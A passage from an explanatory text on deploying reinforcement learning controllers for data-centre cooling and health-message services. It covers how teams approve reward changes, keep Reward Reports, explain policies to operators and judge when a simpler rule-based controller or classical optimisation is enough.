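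Gazi and colleagues organise such work as a repeated cycle. The algorithm learns during a deployment, researchers analyse the data between deployments, and the team uses the results to redesign the system before the next one. During the analysis, people can question the reward itself, which the algorithm takes as given. In a service that runs continuously, the phases overlap, and a team may study earlier data while the current version is still learning. Trella and colleagues planned to use their findings from Oralytics to redesign the algorithm for a second phase, a randomised trial.

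### Changing the reward

Public funding rules required Trella and colleagues to register the whole intervention in advance, including its algorithm. If they had changed the reward partway through, other scientists could not have known what the trial had tested. Commercial systems have no such requirement, so each needs its own rule for changing the reward. Engineers can propose a change, but the person who answers for the outcome, such as the facility manager or the clinician, should approve it. The learning system should not be able to edit the reward.

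Before training on a proposed reward, the team can use it to rescore saved trajectories. They should review every pair whose ranking changes, because a policy trained on the new reward will learn those reversed preferences. If the changes are intended, the team can train a policy, run it in shadow mode, and then deploy it within narrow limits, even if the previous version was allowed wider ones.

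Returns from before and after the change are on different scales. Suppose the old reward for a building subtracts 1 point per kilowatt-hour, and the new one also subtracts 2 points for each degree-hour of excess warmth:

| | Electricity (kWh) | Excess warmth (degree-hours) | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 100 | 10 | −100 | −120 |
| New policy | 108 | 2 | −108 | −112 |

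A chart of daily returns would drop from −100 to −112 on the day of the change, as if the system had got worse. In fact, its performance has improved by 8 points under the new reward and declined by 8 under the old one. The only fair way to decide whether the change is worthwhile is to look at the measured outcomes and judge whether 8 degree-hours of comfort are worth 8 kilowatt-hours. Logs should store outcomes as well as rewards so that the team can rescore old days.

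The system also changes for reasons unrelated to the reward. Luo and colleagues point out that a chiller's efficiency jumps as soon as someone cleans its heat exchanger. A new reward introduced that week would appear to have caused the improvement. Alternating the old and new rewards by day avoids this problem in a building, but it works badly for toothbrushing messages because Monday's message may still affect Tuesday's brushing. For messages, researchers should assign the two rewards to different people.

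### Reward Reports

Staff leave, and a weight of 2 on excess warmth soon becomes a number that nobody can explain. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document that records what a system optimises, which other measures its designers considered and why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards appropriate. It also lists the conditions for revising it, such as unexpected behaviour or a change in the surroundings. An entry for a cooling plant might read:

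- **Objective:** least energy used by the chiller plant.
- **Left out:** the fans that blow air through the building, which may work harder if the water is warmer.
- **Assumption:** the sensor in the supply pipe is accurate to within 1 °F.
- **Review if:** two neighbouring sensors differ by more than 2 °F, or fan energy rises by 5%.
- **Approval:** the facility manager.

The most useful line in a reward report is probably the one about what the reward leaves out, because the next engineer can use it to see which outcomes to measure separately. Gilbert and colleagues want regulators and courts to be able to use the reports too, and recommend them for outside oversight of safety-critical systems. A report's value depends on people updating it after the system does something unexpected.

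The deployments described here recorded some of this information in other forms, though a Reward Report would also give the reasons for design choices. Luo and colleagues kept a configuration file for each site listing its sensors, actions, objective and constraints, and the Oralytics team had a registered protocol and a fault log.

### What operators need to know

Operators can't supervise a system if they can't tell its normal behaviour from a fault. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that the operators of a large supercomputer will be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. In the commercial buildings, the agent often made the cooling towers work harder than the old controller did, because colder water from the towers saves more energy in the chillers than the extra work uses. An operator who didn't know this might reasonably have thought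 the agent was wasting energy and switched it off.

A useful display would show the proposed change, its predicted effect, the limit it comes closest to and what will happen if the system hands back control. Design choices can also help. Luo and colleagues had the agent minimise energy use over a fixed period instead of using a discount factor, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

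Another approach is to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the policy. *LC-Opt* (2025) did this for a simulated supercomputer's cooling tower. The tree earned about 7% less reward than the neural network. Its first questions were about the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (which reflects humidity as well as heat) and the temperature of the supplied water, as an engineer would expect. But the tree was 17 levels deep with 848 possible endings, so an operator could follow only the first few questions. A tree for the valves that distribute coolant matched its network less closely. An explanation drawn from such a tree describes the tree rather than the policy it imitates, so it may be wrong in the unusual case that made the operator ask.

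### When a simpler controller is enough

The controller that *LC-Opt* compares with reinforcement learning follows a few short rules, so operators can predict what it will do next. If no server cabinet asks for more cooling, it lets the coolant get 0.1 °C warmer. If the cabinets send two or more requests, it cools the liquid by 0.3 °C for each one. It always keeps the coolant between 18 °C and 30 °C. Where engineers can model a plant's physics well, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* recommends classical optimisation, which gives the same answer every time and whose calculations people can check.

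A fair comparison requires tuning the old controller first, as was done before the field study, because tuning alone may deliver much of the saving. The learned system's additional saving must then cover its cost. Suppose installation costs $50,000 and upkeep $10,000 a year. At a plant with an annual energy bill of $200,000, an additional saving of 9% is worth $18,000 a year, so the system takes more than six years to pay for itself. At a plant with ten times the energy bill and the same costs, it takes under four months. Luo and colleagues found that no standard algorithm worked without significant changes, so the owner of a small building should expect to spend more on engineering than on software.

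A controller should not go live if it has no safe state to fall back to, or if its mistakes do irreversible harm before anyone could notice them. Nor should any system whose important outcomes nobody can measure, since its operators would have no evidence for moving to the next stage and no signal for withdrawing it. The same applies if the people affected disagree about the objective and have had no say in it. A message service that users can silence may reasonably start with a rough reward and improve it, but a controller for a hospital's ventilation should wait until someone can say who will monitor it overnight and what they will do if it fails.
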